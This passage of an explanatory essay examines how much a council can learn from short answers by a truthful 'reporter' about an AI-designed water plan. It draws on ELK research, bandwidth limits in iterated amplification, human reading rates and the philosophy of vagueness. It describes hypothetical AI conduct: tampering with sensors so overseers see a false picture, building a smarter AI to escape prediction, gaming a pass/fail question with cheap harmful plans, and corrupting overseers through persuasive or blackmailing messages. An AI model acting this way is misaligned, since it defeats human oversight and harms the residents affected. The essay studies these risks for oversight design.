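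Nixon's main theorem extends the counting argument to this setting. If one of the receiver's groups contains more than 2ᴿ of the sender's groups, and that receiver's group keeps occurring, then messages of R bits per step cannot distinguish all the sender's groups within it, so some misunderstanding will remain whatever code the two use. In one small simulation, the sender had 781 groups and the receiver had 289. If all the groups were equally common, the sender would need at least log₂(781/289), or about 1.43, bits per step.

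The sender needs far fewer bits if some groups are much more common than others and the sender accounts for what the receiver can already distinguish. In the same simulation, with nearly optimal behaviour, a sender that ignored the receiver's knowledge would need 2.39 bits per step, while one that used it would need only 0.08. This supports the idea that short messages can be enough between parties who already share much of their knowledge. But the simulation concerns knowledge of events, not the meanings of words, and nobody has measured the corresponding groups for real people and AI systems.

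Nixon's threshold also applies to understanding the AI's intent in full, and the council needs much less than that. A council can fall far below the threshold and still vote correctly. Nixon acknowledges that the bound counts distinctions that don't affect the best decision, and names removing them as an open problem.

### Limits on telling an AI what people want

The council's question is a message from people to the AI. Several recent results show limits on how well people can convey what they want, and these limits may also apply to a single decisive question.

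*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats human feedback as a channel with two stages. A person first turns what they want into a judgment, then expresses that judgment as a signal, such as a rating. Each stage can carry only a limited amount of information, and the stage that can carry less limits the whole channel.

Cao's lower bound assumes that the person is equally likely to want any of M things. For each of them there is an action that suits it, with a loss of at most ε on a scale from 0 to 1. Any action that fails to match what the person wants has a loss of at least ε + Δ. If the signal carries at most C bits, the AI's average loss is at least

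(ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M)

or zero if this is negative. The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that links the information someone has to their chance of guessing wrong. If there are 1,024 possible wishes, the signal carries one bit, a correct action has no loss and a wrong one has a loss of 1, then the average loss is at least 0.8.

Cao stresses that collecting more data does not lower this bound. This is true in the model because each new signal comes with a newly drawn wish. If a council answers several questions about the same wish, the information adds up. After nine independent one-bit signals about one of 1,024 wishes, the bound falls to zero.

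The bound is also zero for a single vote to approve or reject. The theorem requires a different action for each possible wish, so with only two actions, M can be at most 2. The bound becomes important when the AI has to *design* the plan. If there are 1,024 possible water plans, each suited to different priorities, the AI needs at least eight bits about those priorities to bring its average loss down to 0.1. People can therefore judge a finished plan with much less communication than the AI needs to design a suitable one.

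Rodriguez Dominguez studies a system whose only information about the true standard comes from human signals, such as labels and preferences. The main theorem also assumes that training eventually finds the best fit to those signals, and that this fit falls short of the true standard by at least some fixed amount. The system's error then stays at least that far above the minimum, however much data it gets. The last assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Another theorem derives an error floor from a more informative premise, that the human signals carry fewer bits about the true standard than the best achievable accuracy requires.

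Other sources of information can lower or remove this floor. In a test on school mathematics problems, a score based on the human signal alone picked the correct solution from a pair 69.6% of the time. The rate rose to 98.3% when Rodriguez Dominguez gave equal weight to a check against the right answer. A reporter can learn about lead and pipes from measurements, so the floor need not apply to facts about the plan. It has fewer independent ways to learn how the council weighs safe water against a family's farm, though past votes and public debates might help.

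In both of these models, information flows from people to the AI, so the models limit how well the AI can know what people want, not how much people can learn from its answers. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies messages in both directions. N agents, some human and some AI, have M objectives, each of which gives every possible state of the world a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different information and possibly different beliefs. They exchange messages until, with high probability, every two agents' expected values for each objective are within ε of each other.

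Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, any method of communication needs a number of bits at least proportional to

M × N² × log(1/ε)

The agents in this proof are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, and know what kinds of information the others have. Real people would presumably find agreement harder. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives. But the result is a worst case, and many real disagreements may take far less communication to resolve.

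For the council, the most useful part of the bound is the factor M, the number of objectives. Agreeing with the AI about 1,000 separate consequences would make the bound 1,000 times higher than agreeing about one. Nayebi notes that the framework also covers agreement about the best action alone, which can be a single objective. With one objective and two agents, the bound is small, and going from agreement within 10% to agreement within 1% only doubles it. This favours asking directly about the decision, as long as the council can say what would make the decision right.

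A stricter version of the bound replaces log(1/ε) with Dν + log(1/ε), where D is the number of possible states and ν measures how far apart the agents' starting beliefs are. With 2⁴⁰ states and a ν of 0.1, Dν is about 110 billion. But this version covers only conversations in which the agents first construct a shared set of starting beliefs by a particular method and no single bit can count as very strong evidence. A council that believes a truthful reporter does not have to follow that process.

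The factor N² matters if the councillors disagree among themselves. If nine of them must agree with the AI and with one another, N rises from 2 to 10 and the bound becomes 25 times as high. They can avoid this by voting. Each councillor asks whether the plan meets their own standard and votes according to the answer. This takes nine answers and doesn't require any agreement about values.

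## What a true short answer leaves out

A councillor who does not want one question to decide the vote will probably ask about particular results, such as "Will every district have safe water?" The council may get a true "yes" and still dislike what happens, because many different outcomes make that answer true.

### Grain

The *grain* of a set of questions is the size of the groups of outcomes that share the same answers to all of them. Coarse questions leave large groups, which can contain very different outcomes.

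More bits mean smaller groups on average, but a small group can still contain the outcomes that the council most needs to tell apart. Suppose the highest lead level in any home will be a whole number from 0 to 31 parts per billion, all equally likely, and the city must act if it is above 15. Four yes/no questions could establish the remainder when the level is divided by 16. That gives four bits and leaves only two levels in each group, but each pair, such as 3 and 19, has one level within the limit and one above it. From the single question "Will it be above 15?", the council would get only one bit, with 16 levels left in each group, but it would learn whether the city must act.

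Ten yes/no answers about when a pumping station will open could identify the exact day from nearly three years of possible dates, yet reveal nothing about lead, bills or the farm.

The reporter's translation also loses detail, since it has to turn the AI's detailed model into terms that people use. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's notice on ELK suggests that an intuitive translation can usually be applied even to strange situations, but obscures parts of them that matter for predicting what comes next. The reporter could then have a true answer to every question the council asks, even though the council's terms are too coarse to show what is strange about the plan.

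### Five things missing from "yes"

Suppose the council and the reporter agree that "safe" means no more than 15 parts per billion of lead, and that the question is about the end of the ten years. The reporter answers "yes". Each row of this table gives two outcomes that fit the answer.

| What the "yes" leaves open | One possible outcome | Another possible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| How much | Lead is at 2 parts per billion everywhere | Lead is at 14 parts per billion everywhere |
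| When | The water is safe for all ten years | Lead is far above the limit from year three to year six, and falls once the pipes are gone |
| Who bears the cost | All households share it | Poorer households go without other things to pay for water, and a family loses its farm |
| How | The city replaces the lead pipes | The city shuts off the water in the worst streets, and people there buy it in bottles |
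| What the question takes for granted | Every district still has residents | The city has cleared one district to enlarge the reservoir, and every *remaining* district has safe water |

Even if each row had only these two possibilities, 32 combinations would fit the same "yes".

A gap is usually easy to close once somebody has noticed it. The question "Will lead in any home exceed 5 parts per billion on any day of the ten years?" deals with the first two rows and still takes only one answer. Because it covers individual homes instead of districts, an average can't hide high lead levels at one kitchen tap. However, a daily limit can miss exposure that builds up over time.

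The last row is harder because people often don't notice what they have assumed. "Will the discounts still protect poorer households in year eight?" assumes that the discounts protect them at the start. If they never do, "yes" is false, and "no" suggests that the protection existed and then stopped. A reporter limited to those two replies cannot correct the assumption. The council could allow a third reply, "the question assumes something false", and then ask which assumption is false.

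These gaps, like a mismatch between concepts, matter more if the AI searched for a plan that would pass. Shutting off a street's water is much cheaper than digging up its pipes, so a search for the cheapest plan that passes the safe-water question is quite likely to find that option, which a human engineer would hardly have considered.

### When the AI's model no longer contains the answer

So far, the AI's model has contained the missing facts, and a better question would have brought them out. The essay *structural proxies* argues that solving ELK would get people most of the way to solving alignment, because they could ask a system "is this going to go wrong" and get the important details. But in early 2022, a group of alignment researchers described two kinds of plan in which a reporter that translates faithfully might still answer "yes" to even the simple question about the diamond after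 a thief has taken it.

In the first kind of plan, the AI permanently tampers with all of the SmartVault's sensors in a way that they can't detect. It makes them show what they would have shown if it had done nothing. After that, a thief may or may not come for the diamond.

The predictor only has to forecast what the sensors will show. Before the tampering, it has to track the real diamond, because a theft would change the picture. Afterwards, the real diamond can't affect any picture, so the predictor can make perfect forecasts without any record of where it is. It still has to track the diamond in the false feed, which behaves exactly as the real one would have if the AI had done nothing. The simplest way to do this is to reuse the part of the model that used to represent the real diamond.

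The model then contains only the diamond on the screen. A direct translator looks up that diamond's position, finds it on the pedestal and answers "yes", whatever has happened in the room. The translation is accurate, but the model no longer contains the fact the owner asked about.

The researchers said only that a predictor could work this way, not that one is likely to. They said it would be just as accurate as a predictor that tracks both diamonds, and slightly more efficient. Training that rewards accurate forecasts would therefore not reward it for tracking the real diamond.

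The owner can get the missing information in this case by asking "Has anyone tampered with the sensors?" The predictor must contain the answer, because dropping the real diamond is safe only if the sensors will never again show the truth.

That question also fails against the second kind of plan, in which the AI builds another AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't forecast what the new AI will do, only that the sensors will go on showing what they would have shown anyway. Similarly, someone who plays chess against Magnus Carlsen can't predict his next move but can predict who will win. Once the new AI exists, a predictor that saves computation might model only the sensor pictures, and no longer model whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. A direct translator could then plausibly report a diamond on the pedestal and no tampering.

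Asking "Does the plan build an AI that could tamper with the sensors?" would help here too. But the owner began by asking about a diamond, and now also has to ask about sensors and about building other AIs. The researchers acknowledged that some question would reveal the problem in each case. They worried that there might be many more such cases, and that the owner would need to know all of them before trusting a "yes" about the diamond.

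One general question might cover the whole series: "Do your forecasts still depend on where the real diamond is?" In both cases the correct answer is "no", which would warn the owner to disregard the reporter's answers about the diamond. However, this question is about how the predictor works, and a truthful reporter as defined here only has to report what the model represents about the world. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes later work by the Alignment Research Center that aims to distinguish cases where a model predicts that the diamond will really stay from cases where it predicts that someone will make it appear to stay. If the method did this by detecting that a forecast had been produced in an unusual way, the owner wouldn't have to think of the right question first.

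### Looking into the planner

In the discussion that followed, one commenter objected that an AI can't use information it doesn't have. If no part of the system contains the information that the thief will succeed, the system can't be deliberately arranging the theft. If some part does contain it, the reporter should be able to read that part. The commenter imagined a single network in which a predictor, a planner that chooses the actions and a reporter all draw on the same computation. Any information the planner had about its reasons for building another AI would then be available to the reporter.

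The researchers largely accepted this. They concluded that their cases show a difficulty for a reporter without access to the planner, and that the original ELK report had not said such access was necessary.

Access to the planner helps only if the planner contains information about why it chose a sequence, though. A second commenter pointed out that in the original design the planner may be little more than the search that Christiano and colleagues described. A brute-force search can find a sequence that fools the sensors without representing anywhere why the sequence scores well. The first commenter had a different reason for thinking that a separate planner was hopeless in the worst case, which was that the planner may contain this information when the predictor does not. Similarly, plagiarism is easy to commit but hard to detect from the finished text alone.

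For the water plan, the equivalent of the first case would be an AI trained to forecast the city's laboratory results, and a step that moves all the sampling to homes without lead pipes. Lead in the other homes would then never show up in a result, so the AI could stop modelling it. But a city is much harder to fool for ten years than a camera, because residents taste the water, doctors test children's blood, and newspapers report what the doctors find. If the AI has to forecast any of that, it has to keep modelling the lead.

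### Longer replies

The council could also let the reporter say more, most simply by answering with a number. If it asks for the highest lead level in any home and permits any whole number from 0 to 1,023, one reply can carry up to ten bits, and the council learns at once whether the level is 2 or 14.

A range, such as "between 4 and 9", also shows how sure the AI is. There are 524,800 possible ranges within the same limits, so a range can carry up to 19 bits. The extra bits are useful when the AI's model is poor. If the AI answered "between 1 and 400", the council would know that the city needs to do more measuring before the vote, whereas a single best guess of 12 would look reassuring.

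Unlike either of these, a paragraph can reject a false assumption, explain that the water is safe because the city has shut off certain streets, and mention the farming family although nobody asked about farms. Written English carries about one bit per character because much of it is predictable. At five characters a word, a 100-word paragraph carries about 500 bits, as much as 500 yes/no answers when yes and no are equally likely each time.

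When the council asks for a paragraph instead of a yes/no answer, it no longer picks the subject itself. Whoever or whatever writes the paragraph has to choose a hundred words from everything the AI knows about the plan, and can leave out the one fact that would have changed the vote even if every sentence is true. The council also has to read the paragraph, so what it learns is limited by how much a reader can take in rather than by the size of the reply.

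### How fast people take things in

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed measurements from most of the past century and concluded that people can take in, think about and act on information at only about 10 bits per second. The senses gather roughly a billion bits per second.

To measure the rate for a task, researchers estimate how many different things a person could do in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits each key. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, which at one bit per character makes 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that this is like choosing among about 1,000 different strings of letters each second. The council could get about that many different sets of answers from ten yes/no questions.

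Tasks without typing give similar results. Zheng and Meister calculated that a champion who inspected a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded took in about 12 bits per second. Another champion memorised the order of a pack of cards at about 18 bits per second. A third memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about five bits per second. Each binary digit can record one yes/no answer, so this person could in principle have memorised the roughly 1,450 answers needed to work out which of the city's 18,000 homes would have unsafe water.

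Ordinary reading is faster than any of these, at 28 to 45 bits per second in Zheng and Meister's table. Suppose the forecasts behind the water plan fill 1,000 pages of 400 words, or about two million bits. A councillor would need 12 to 20 hours to read them at those rates, or 56 hours at 10 bits per second, which is a lot for someone part-time but not impossible. Even at 10 bits per second, a reader takes in 36,000 bits an hour, while someone who asks one yes/no question a minute gets at most 60. If the council's only aim were to take in information, reading would be better than asking yes/no questions.

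Delivering long documents isn't difficult either. A typical American home can download 262 million bits per second, according to a *New York Times* article on the research (Zimmer, 2024). But no reader could absorb a fully detailed forecast. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits per second, day and night, for a hundred years would accumulate less than four gigabytes. Stating a completely arbitrary standard for the plan's 2⁴⁰ outcomes at that rate would take about 3,500 years.

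### Is it really 10 bits per second?

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates (*Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, Case Western Reserve University, 2025). This hardly matters for the council, since reviewing a water plan is a conscious task.

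A more relevant worry is that the figure depends on what researchers count. Speech carries an estimated 39 or so bits per second if they count sounds and about 13 if they count words, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025). *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that Zheng and Meister's rate covers only distinctions that change the outcome of a given task. That works well for typing, where the correct key is clear. Nobody has a comparable list of correct responses for understanding a forecast, so we don't know how fast people understand plans.

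People could well weigh up a forecast more slowly than they read it. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated how fast people can select and prioritise information. They varied how uncertain the material was and how long participants saw it, and calculated a limit of about 3 to 4 bits per second from how often participants answered correctly. If weighing up a forecast were that slow, 1,000 pages would take between 140 and 185 hours, or about a month of full-time work. This is only a rough guide, because the experiment used simple perceptual decisions.

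People are also poor judges of how much they have taken in. Our visual resolution drops drastically a few degrees from the centre of our gaze, as Zheng and Meister point out, yet most of us feel that we see a whole scene in sharp detail. Something similar probably happens with long documents, and a councillor who has skimmed 1,000 pages is likely to feel better informed than one who has heard 40 careful answers, whether or not that is true.

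### Keeping messages short on purpose

Some designs for overseeing AI limit people to very short messages even though they could read much longer ones. The best-known example comes from *iterated distillation and amplification*, a training method proposed by Paul Christiano, the first-named author of the ELK report. In the amplification step, an overseer solves problems with the help of AI assistants. In the distillation step, engineers train a new AI to do what the overseer and assistants did together. The new AI supplies the next round of assistants, and the process repeats.

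*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of overseer that readers of Christiano's work might have in mind. A *high-bandwidth overseer* is a person who spends between 15 minutes and a day on a task and may look at as much of the material as time allows. A *low-bandwidth overseer* may look only at inputs from a limited set, and the same limit applies to results from assistants. It can pass larger pieces of information to other copies of itself, but only without looking at them.

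Saunders reports Christiano's guess that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs (about 27 bits) would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits) would probably be unsafe. Saunders translates this range into 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 5 to 20 arbitrary lowercase letters. At Zheng and Meister's five bits per word, it would be about 5 to 20 words. Most people can read that much in a few seconds, so the limit does not come from reading speed.

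The reason is security. Some message might exist that would turn an overseer against the system's purpose. It could be a misleading philosophical argument, a blackmail threat, or a human version of an *adversarial example*, an input built to make an AI model malfunction. The system uses a great many copies of the overseer, and a corrupted copy can pass the message on to the rest.

If the set of inputs were small enough, people could check for such messages in advance. Saunders notes that one could, in principle, record what the overseer does with every possible input and replace the person with the resulting table. One person who spent a minute on each of 10⁸ inputs would need about 190 years without sleep, so a large team could do it. For 10³⁰ inputs, a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 30 trillion years.

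Larger sets of possible messages are also more likely to contain a dangerous one. Suppose, for illustration, that one possible message in a billion would corrupt its reader. A set of 10⁸ messages would probably contain none, while a set of 10³⁰ would contain about 10²¹, and a capable AI would only have to find one.

True statements can still pose this danger, because a threat can be true and so can every sentence of a one-sided argument. A 100-word paragraph carries about five times as many bits as the inputs that Christiano thought unsafe. A hundred yes/no answers can carry as many bits as one of those inputs. They seem less dangerous than a paragraph with the same number of bits, because the councillor chose the questions and the reporter can't choose which true answer to give. An AI could influence the answers only by proposing a different plan.

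The council therefore can't just ask for as much information as it can read. A message long enough for the reporter to describe an unexpected harm is also long enough for it to argue persuasively for ignoring that harm. Nobody has measured how long a message must be to become dangerous, and Christiano's two guesses are 73 bits apart. Identifying the water plan's outcome would take 40 yes/no answers, or 40 bits, which is between the two guesses.

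### What is lost in small pieces

Short messages also have a drawback that counting bits doesn't measure. Saunders reports an objection from Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, that people draw on implicit knowledge when they see a whole task and can't break all of that knowledge into explicit steps. A translator who sees a sentence two words at a time will translate it badly. Christiano accepts that low-bandwidth overseers would do some tasks worse than an ordinary person, and suggests that they could learn to make safe use of outside help, such as human translators. In the case of a water plan, an experienced engineer might leaf through the full forecasts and sense that the treatment costs are too low, without being able to say which yes/no question would have revealed the problem.

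Christiano has argued that small pieces can reveal more than one might expect. In a game he tried three times, two players argue about what a picture shows, and a judge may look at only one pixel. One player might say the picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears, and defend the claim about the ears by saying that two lines meet at an angle of 60 degrees. The claims get simpler until the players disagree about one pixel, which the judge checks. Christiano thought the honest player could win quite easily.

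A commenter on Saunders's essay pointed out that this works only if the judge can understand the difference between the possible answers in explicit terms. People can reliably tell apart photographs of two people who look alike, but often can't explain how. In such a case, the honest player would have no chain of simpler claims to offer. Another commenter expected explicit reasoning with a very large budget to outperform intuition on enough kinds of problems, but agreed that the whole approach would otherwise be in serious trouble.

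Commenters also discussed combining the two kinds of oversight by having a high-bandwidth system design the low-bandwidth overseer. If a message had already corrupted the first system, that system might hide the same message in the design and corrupt the people who checked it. One answer was to keep the first system relatively small. A system with 10²⁰ copies of the overseer might be very likely to fail when one with 10¹⁵ would not, and the smaller one might be enough to do the design work.

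The council could try a modest version of this. A few engineers would read the full forecasts and question the reporter at length, and the councillors would hear only the engineers' short answers. The council would benefit from the engineers' implicit knowledge without the councillors reading any persuasive paragraphs. But it would have to trust that those paragraphs hadn't persuaded the engineers.

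## Questions whose words have no sharp boundary

The counting argument rests on the assumption that every possible outcome gives a yes/no question a definite answer. Many of the questions the council most wants to ask have no clear answer for some outcomes. The answer to "Will every home have an adequate water supply?" is clearly yes if the taps never run dry and clearly no if they run for only an hour a week. But if the water will be off for 250 hours a year in some streets, the reporter may know the date and length of every interruption and still have no good reason to choose "yes" over "no".

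### Vagueness, ambiguity and ignorance

"Will the rate go up in year five?" is *ambiguous*, since "rate" could mean the price of water or the speed at which it flows. The council can fix this by saying which it means. "Is there a lead pipe under 14 Mill Street?" has only one meaning, but if the records are lost and nobody has dug there, people are *ignorant* of the answer. A crew could find out in a morning. "Is a supply that is off for 250 hours a year adequate?" is *vague*, because the question can remain open even when we know everything about the supply.

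The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes vagueness from ignorance by whether any method of inquiry could settle if a word applies. A boy may be a borderline case of "obese" to someone who only looks at him, but a clear case once his mother has calculated his body mass index. He is an *absolute* borderline case only if no possible test could settle whether he is obese.

Speakers can also choose which meaning of an ambiguous word they intend, but they can't give a vague word a sharp boundary. Someone who says "child" can explain that they meant a young person and not somebody's offspring, because the word already has both meanings, but they can't make it literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it.

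Christiano and colleagues' narrow elicitation excludes all borderline cases, so a solution to ELK in their sense would not guarantee anything about the reporter's answers in those cases.

### From a constant supply to none

Imagine 8,761 water supplies in a row. The first never fails, the second is off for one hour a year, the third for two, and so on up to the last, which is off for all 8,760 hours of the year. An ancient style of argument seems to show that every one of them is adequate:

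1. A supply that is off for 0 hours a year is adequate.
2. If a supply that is off for 0 hours is adequate, so is one that is off for 1 hour.
3. If a supply that is off for 1 hour is adequate, so is one that is off for 2 hours.
4. The same goes for each further hour, ending with: if a supply that is off for 8,759 hours is adequate, so is one that is off for 8,760 hours.
5. Therefore, a supply that is off for 8,760 hours a year is adequate.

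The first premise is plainly true. The others also look true, because one hour in a year hardly seems enough to make an adequate supply inadequate. The reasoning repeats one elementary step, from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B". Yet the conclusion is that a home with no water has an adequate supply. The same reasoning in reverse starts with a home that has no water, whose supply is inadequate, and leads to the conclusion that even a supply that never fails is inadequate.

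This is the *sorites* paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap because the original version asked how many grains make one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the puzzle is usually traced to Eubulides, a philosopher of the 4th century BC. It arises with any word that is true of the first thing in a series and false of the last, when neighbouring things hardly differ. "Safe", "affordable" and "fair" are such words, as is "adequate".

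The puzzle becomes practical when the council asks the reporter whether each supply is adequate, in order, and permits only "yes" or "no". The first answer has to be "yes" and the last "no", so at some point the answer must change between two supplies that differ by an hour. People made to answer this way change their answer at different points, and the same person may pick a different point on another day.

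### What a truthful reporter could say

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the argument, and their theories imply different replies for the supply that is off for 250 hours.

*Epistemicism* treats vagueness as a kind of ignorance. The central thesis of Williamson's *Précis of "Vagueness"*, a summary of his book, is that a vague sentence about a borderline case is true or false, but we cannot know which. One of the premises is therefore false. Perhaps a supply that is off for 312 hours is adequate and one off for 313 is not. Williamson thinks that people's use of a word fixes where its line falls, but that nobody can know the whole pattern of use or the rule that leads from use to the line. Someone who guessed correctly near the line would be right by luck and so would not know the answer.

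This view preserves ordinary logic, and so preserves the theory of questions as partitions. If the AI has the same limits as people, its model doesn't contain the answer, and a truthful reporter would have to reply "I don't know". If the AI could somehow locate the line, the council could find it in 14 questions by repeatedly halving the series. But nobody could check the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we could confirm we had the right rule only by checking that it gave the right boundaries, and we don't know those either. For the same reason, nobody could label the training examples that would teach a reporter where the line is.

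Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) sets out *supervaluationism*, on which the meaning of "adequate" is incomplete and can be completed in many acceptable ways. Suppose people could reasonably put the cut-off for an adequate supply anywhere from 50 to 550 hours off. A statement is true if it is true for every cut-off in that range, and false if it is false for every one. "A supply that is off for 250 hours is adequate" is neither, because the answer depends on the cut-off, so a truthful reporter could say neither "yes" nor "no".

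The reporter could still answer some questions about borderline supplies. If the council asks whether a supply that is off for 200 hours is inadequate while one that is off for 250 hours is adequate, the answer is "no" on every cut-off. The answer to "Is there a last adequate supply in the series?" is "yes", because every cut-off produces one. But "Is it this one?" doesn't get a "yes" for any supply, so the search that would take 14 questions on Williamson's theory never finishes. Critics find it hard to accept that a last adequate supply exists when no particular supply can be it. Supervaluationists reply that a sharp boundary would require it to be true of some particular supply that it is the last adequate one, and there is no such supply.

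*Degree theories* let a statement be partly true. Suppose the truth of "this supply is adequate" stays at 1 up to 50 hours, then falls evenly to 0 at 550 hours. At 250 hours it is 0.6, and a truthful reporter would give that figure. Each hour between 50 and 550 lowers the value by 0.002, so on the usual way of scoring "if" statements, each premise about those hours is 0.998 true. We hardly notice each shortfall, but 500 of them add up to the full drop from 1 to 0.

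The 0.6 is not a probability, since nothing is left to find out. It is hard to say what else it measures, or why it should be 0.6 rather than 0.61. Under the usual rules, "this supply is adequate and it is not adequate" would be 0.4 true, though many people would call it simply false. There may also be no single scale of adequacy, because a home with plenty of cloudy water and a home with clear water that often stops need not be comparable.

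| Theory | Is a supply that is off for 250 hours adequate? | What is wrong with the argument | Truthful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | It is or it isn't, and people can't know which | One premise is false | "I don't know", unless the AI can know what people can't |
| Supervaluationism | Neither "it is" nor "it isn't" is true | The premises are not all true, but none in particular is false | Neither "yes" nor "no" |
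| Degree theories | Partly | Many premises are slightly less than true | A number, such as 0.6 |

Philosophers have discussed an omniscient being, much like a truthful reporter, who answers questions about a sorites series. Williamson argued that if several such beings cooperated fully and used any discretion they had in the same cautious way, they would all stop saying "yes" at the same supply, so there would be a sharp line even if vagueness had nothing to do with ignorance. Hawthorne (2005), in *Vagueness and the mind of God*, argued that a supervaluationist should instead expect the being's "yes" to turn gradually into something that was definitely not a "yes", with no first supply at which the reply changed. The council could not use that arrangement because it needs a fixed set of replies, and with a fixed set the reply has to change at some particular supply.

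Cian Dorr's *Vagueness Without Ignorance* (2003) considers what each reply to a vague question would lead the listener to believe. Suppose someone can see that a glass is between 60% and 70% full, and a person who can't see it asks whether it is "pretty full". A "yes" would make the listener expect a fuller glass and a "no" an emptier one, so either would lower the listener's confidence that it is between 60% and 70% full. "I don't know" would also mislead, by suggesting that the speaker can't see the glass properly. It would be the right reply to "Is the glass at least 65% full?", because there is a fact the speaker doesn't know. For "pretty full", Dorr suggests replies such as "it's a borderline case" or "it's around two-thirds full".

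A reporter allowed only two replies can't say either of those. So whichever theory is right, a truthful reporter needs at least a third reply for borderline cases.

### Adding "unclear"

Dorr illustrates the gain with two explorers who look for fruit trees in a jungle. Each can make only two sounds, a hoot for a tree with more fruit and a yelp for one with less. When one of them finds a tree with a middling amount, either sound could mislead the other explorer. If the listener can see that the speaker has found a tree, silence becomes a third option. The speaker will keep silent about middling trees, and the listener will come to expect this. Silence then means "middling", and the hoot and yelp become more informative because each now rules out middling trees.

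Allowing the answer "unclear" would have the same effect. It would warn the council about borderline cases, and a plain "yes" would mean more because it would rule out a supply that only barely qualified. The council should keep "unclear" separate from "I don't know", because sending a crew to dig may resolve an "I don't know", but digging won't help with an "unclear" case, where the council has to decide something itself.

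But "unclear" has no sharp boundary either. If a single hour can't turn an adequate supply into an inadequate one, it can hardly turn a clearly adequate supply into an unclear one. The council has replaced one blurred boundary with two. Philosophers call this *higher-order vagueness*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to twilight, which lies between day and night but has no exact beginning. Adding "nearly clear" would only create a third blurred boundary, and any finite list of replies has the same problem.

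Some philosophers think higher-order vagueness is an illusion. They point out that ordinary speakers never talk about borderline cases of borderline cases, and Diana Raffman found that a minority of fluent speakers will draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. Defenders answer that people also avoid saying "a million million", even though the phrase makes sense. Bobzien (2013), in *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings*, argues that those who call the idea incoherent or paradoxical have confused it with a different kind of borderline borderline case, and that the supposed paradoxes disappear once we separate the two.

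How much this matters to the council depends on what it does after hearing "unclear". If it looks more closely, a misplaced boundary does little harm. At worst, the councillors examine a supply that was fine or skip one that was very nearly clear. A rule that "unclear" counts as "no" makes them more cautious, which may be sensible, but their vote then depends entirely on the boundary between "yes" and "unclear", which is as blurred as the original one.

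### Cases nobody foresaw

A word's meaning can settle every case so far and still leave a new one undecided. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this *open texture* in 1945. He pointed out that chemists can tell gold from other metals, but might not know what to call a substance that passed every test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation. Technology later produced an actual case, since "mother" had almost no borderline cases until one woman could provide the egg and another carry the child.

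The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. A rule that bans vehicles from a park has a *core* of settled cases, such as cars, and a *penumbra* of doubtful ones, such as roller skates and toy cars. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in ordinary speech. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an experiment published in 1978 showed that people disagree about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and that individuals also answer inconsistently.

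Suppose the AI proposes to leave 300 remote homes off the mains and give each one a city-owned machine that condenses water from the air. The question "Will every home be connected to the city's water supply?" used to be definite, but nobody has ever had to decide whether a home with such a machine is connected, so past usage doesn't settle it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we should expect absolute borderline cases in unfamiliar situations, because people don't develop criteria before they need them. An AI's search is likely to produce many unfamiliar cases.

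Waismann described open texture as the possibility of vagueness, and thought that more accurate rules could cure vagueness but not open texture. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami objects that Waismann blurred the difference between what words mean and what people know, and was wrong to treat open texture as possible vagueness. However philosophers classify the problem, the council still can't write a definition that covers machines nobody has thought of.

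### Choosing a cut-off

For familiar cases, the obvious remedy is to choose a number. The council could count a supply as "adequate" if it is off for no more than 88 hours a year, about 1% of the time. Every supply then gets a definite answer, the sorites argument fails at a known premise, and the reporter can go back to "yes" and "no". Laws often set cutoffs like this, such as eighteen for adulthood or a threshold of 15 parts per billion for lead in water. Little changes in a person overnight at eighteen, or in water between 15 and 16 parts per billion, but a definite rule is so useful that we accept an arbitrary cutoff.

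However, the new question may no longer be the one that mattered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a riddle about whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him. We could stipulate that "decapitate" means "remove a head" and answer "yes", but we would then be answering a different question that uses the same word.

Under a limit of 88 hours without water a year, a home that loses water for 15 minutes at three every morning fails, because the interruptions add up to 91 hours, but a home that loses it for three and a half days in a heatwave passes, with 84. Almost everyone would say the first household is better off. The council could add limits on the longest single interruption, on interruptions in hot weather and on interruptions to homes with a sick person. Each addition brings the definition closer to what the councillors meant but makes the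 question longer, as happened when they tried to state their whole standard in advance.

A cut-off also gives the AI a target. If more reliable supplies cost more, an AI searching for the cheapest plan that passes will tend to put as many homes as it can just inside the limit. The arbitrary choice between 88 and 100 hours then affects thousands of households instead of the few that would have been near the limit by chance.

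A cut-off can still be a good idea. We can judge one by how simple it is, how much of the word's ordinary usage it preserves and how useful it turns out to be. It misleads only when people forget that they chose it and take the reporter's "yes, adequate" as an answer to the original question.

The council could also follow Dorr's advice and ask for measurements, in this case how many hours the worst-served home will be without water and how long the longest interruption will last. The reporter can then answer without applying the word "adequate". The councillors still have to judge whether the supply is good enough, but only for this plan, so they don't need a cutoff that would settle every other case. This works well for things people can count, but it becomes laborious with dozens of vague words, since each may need several numbers.

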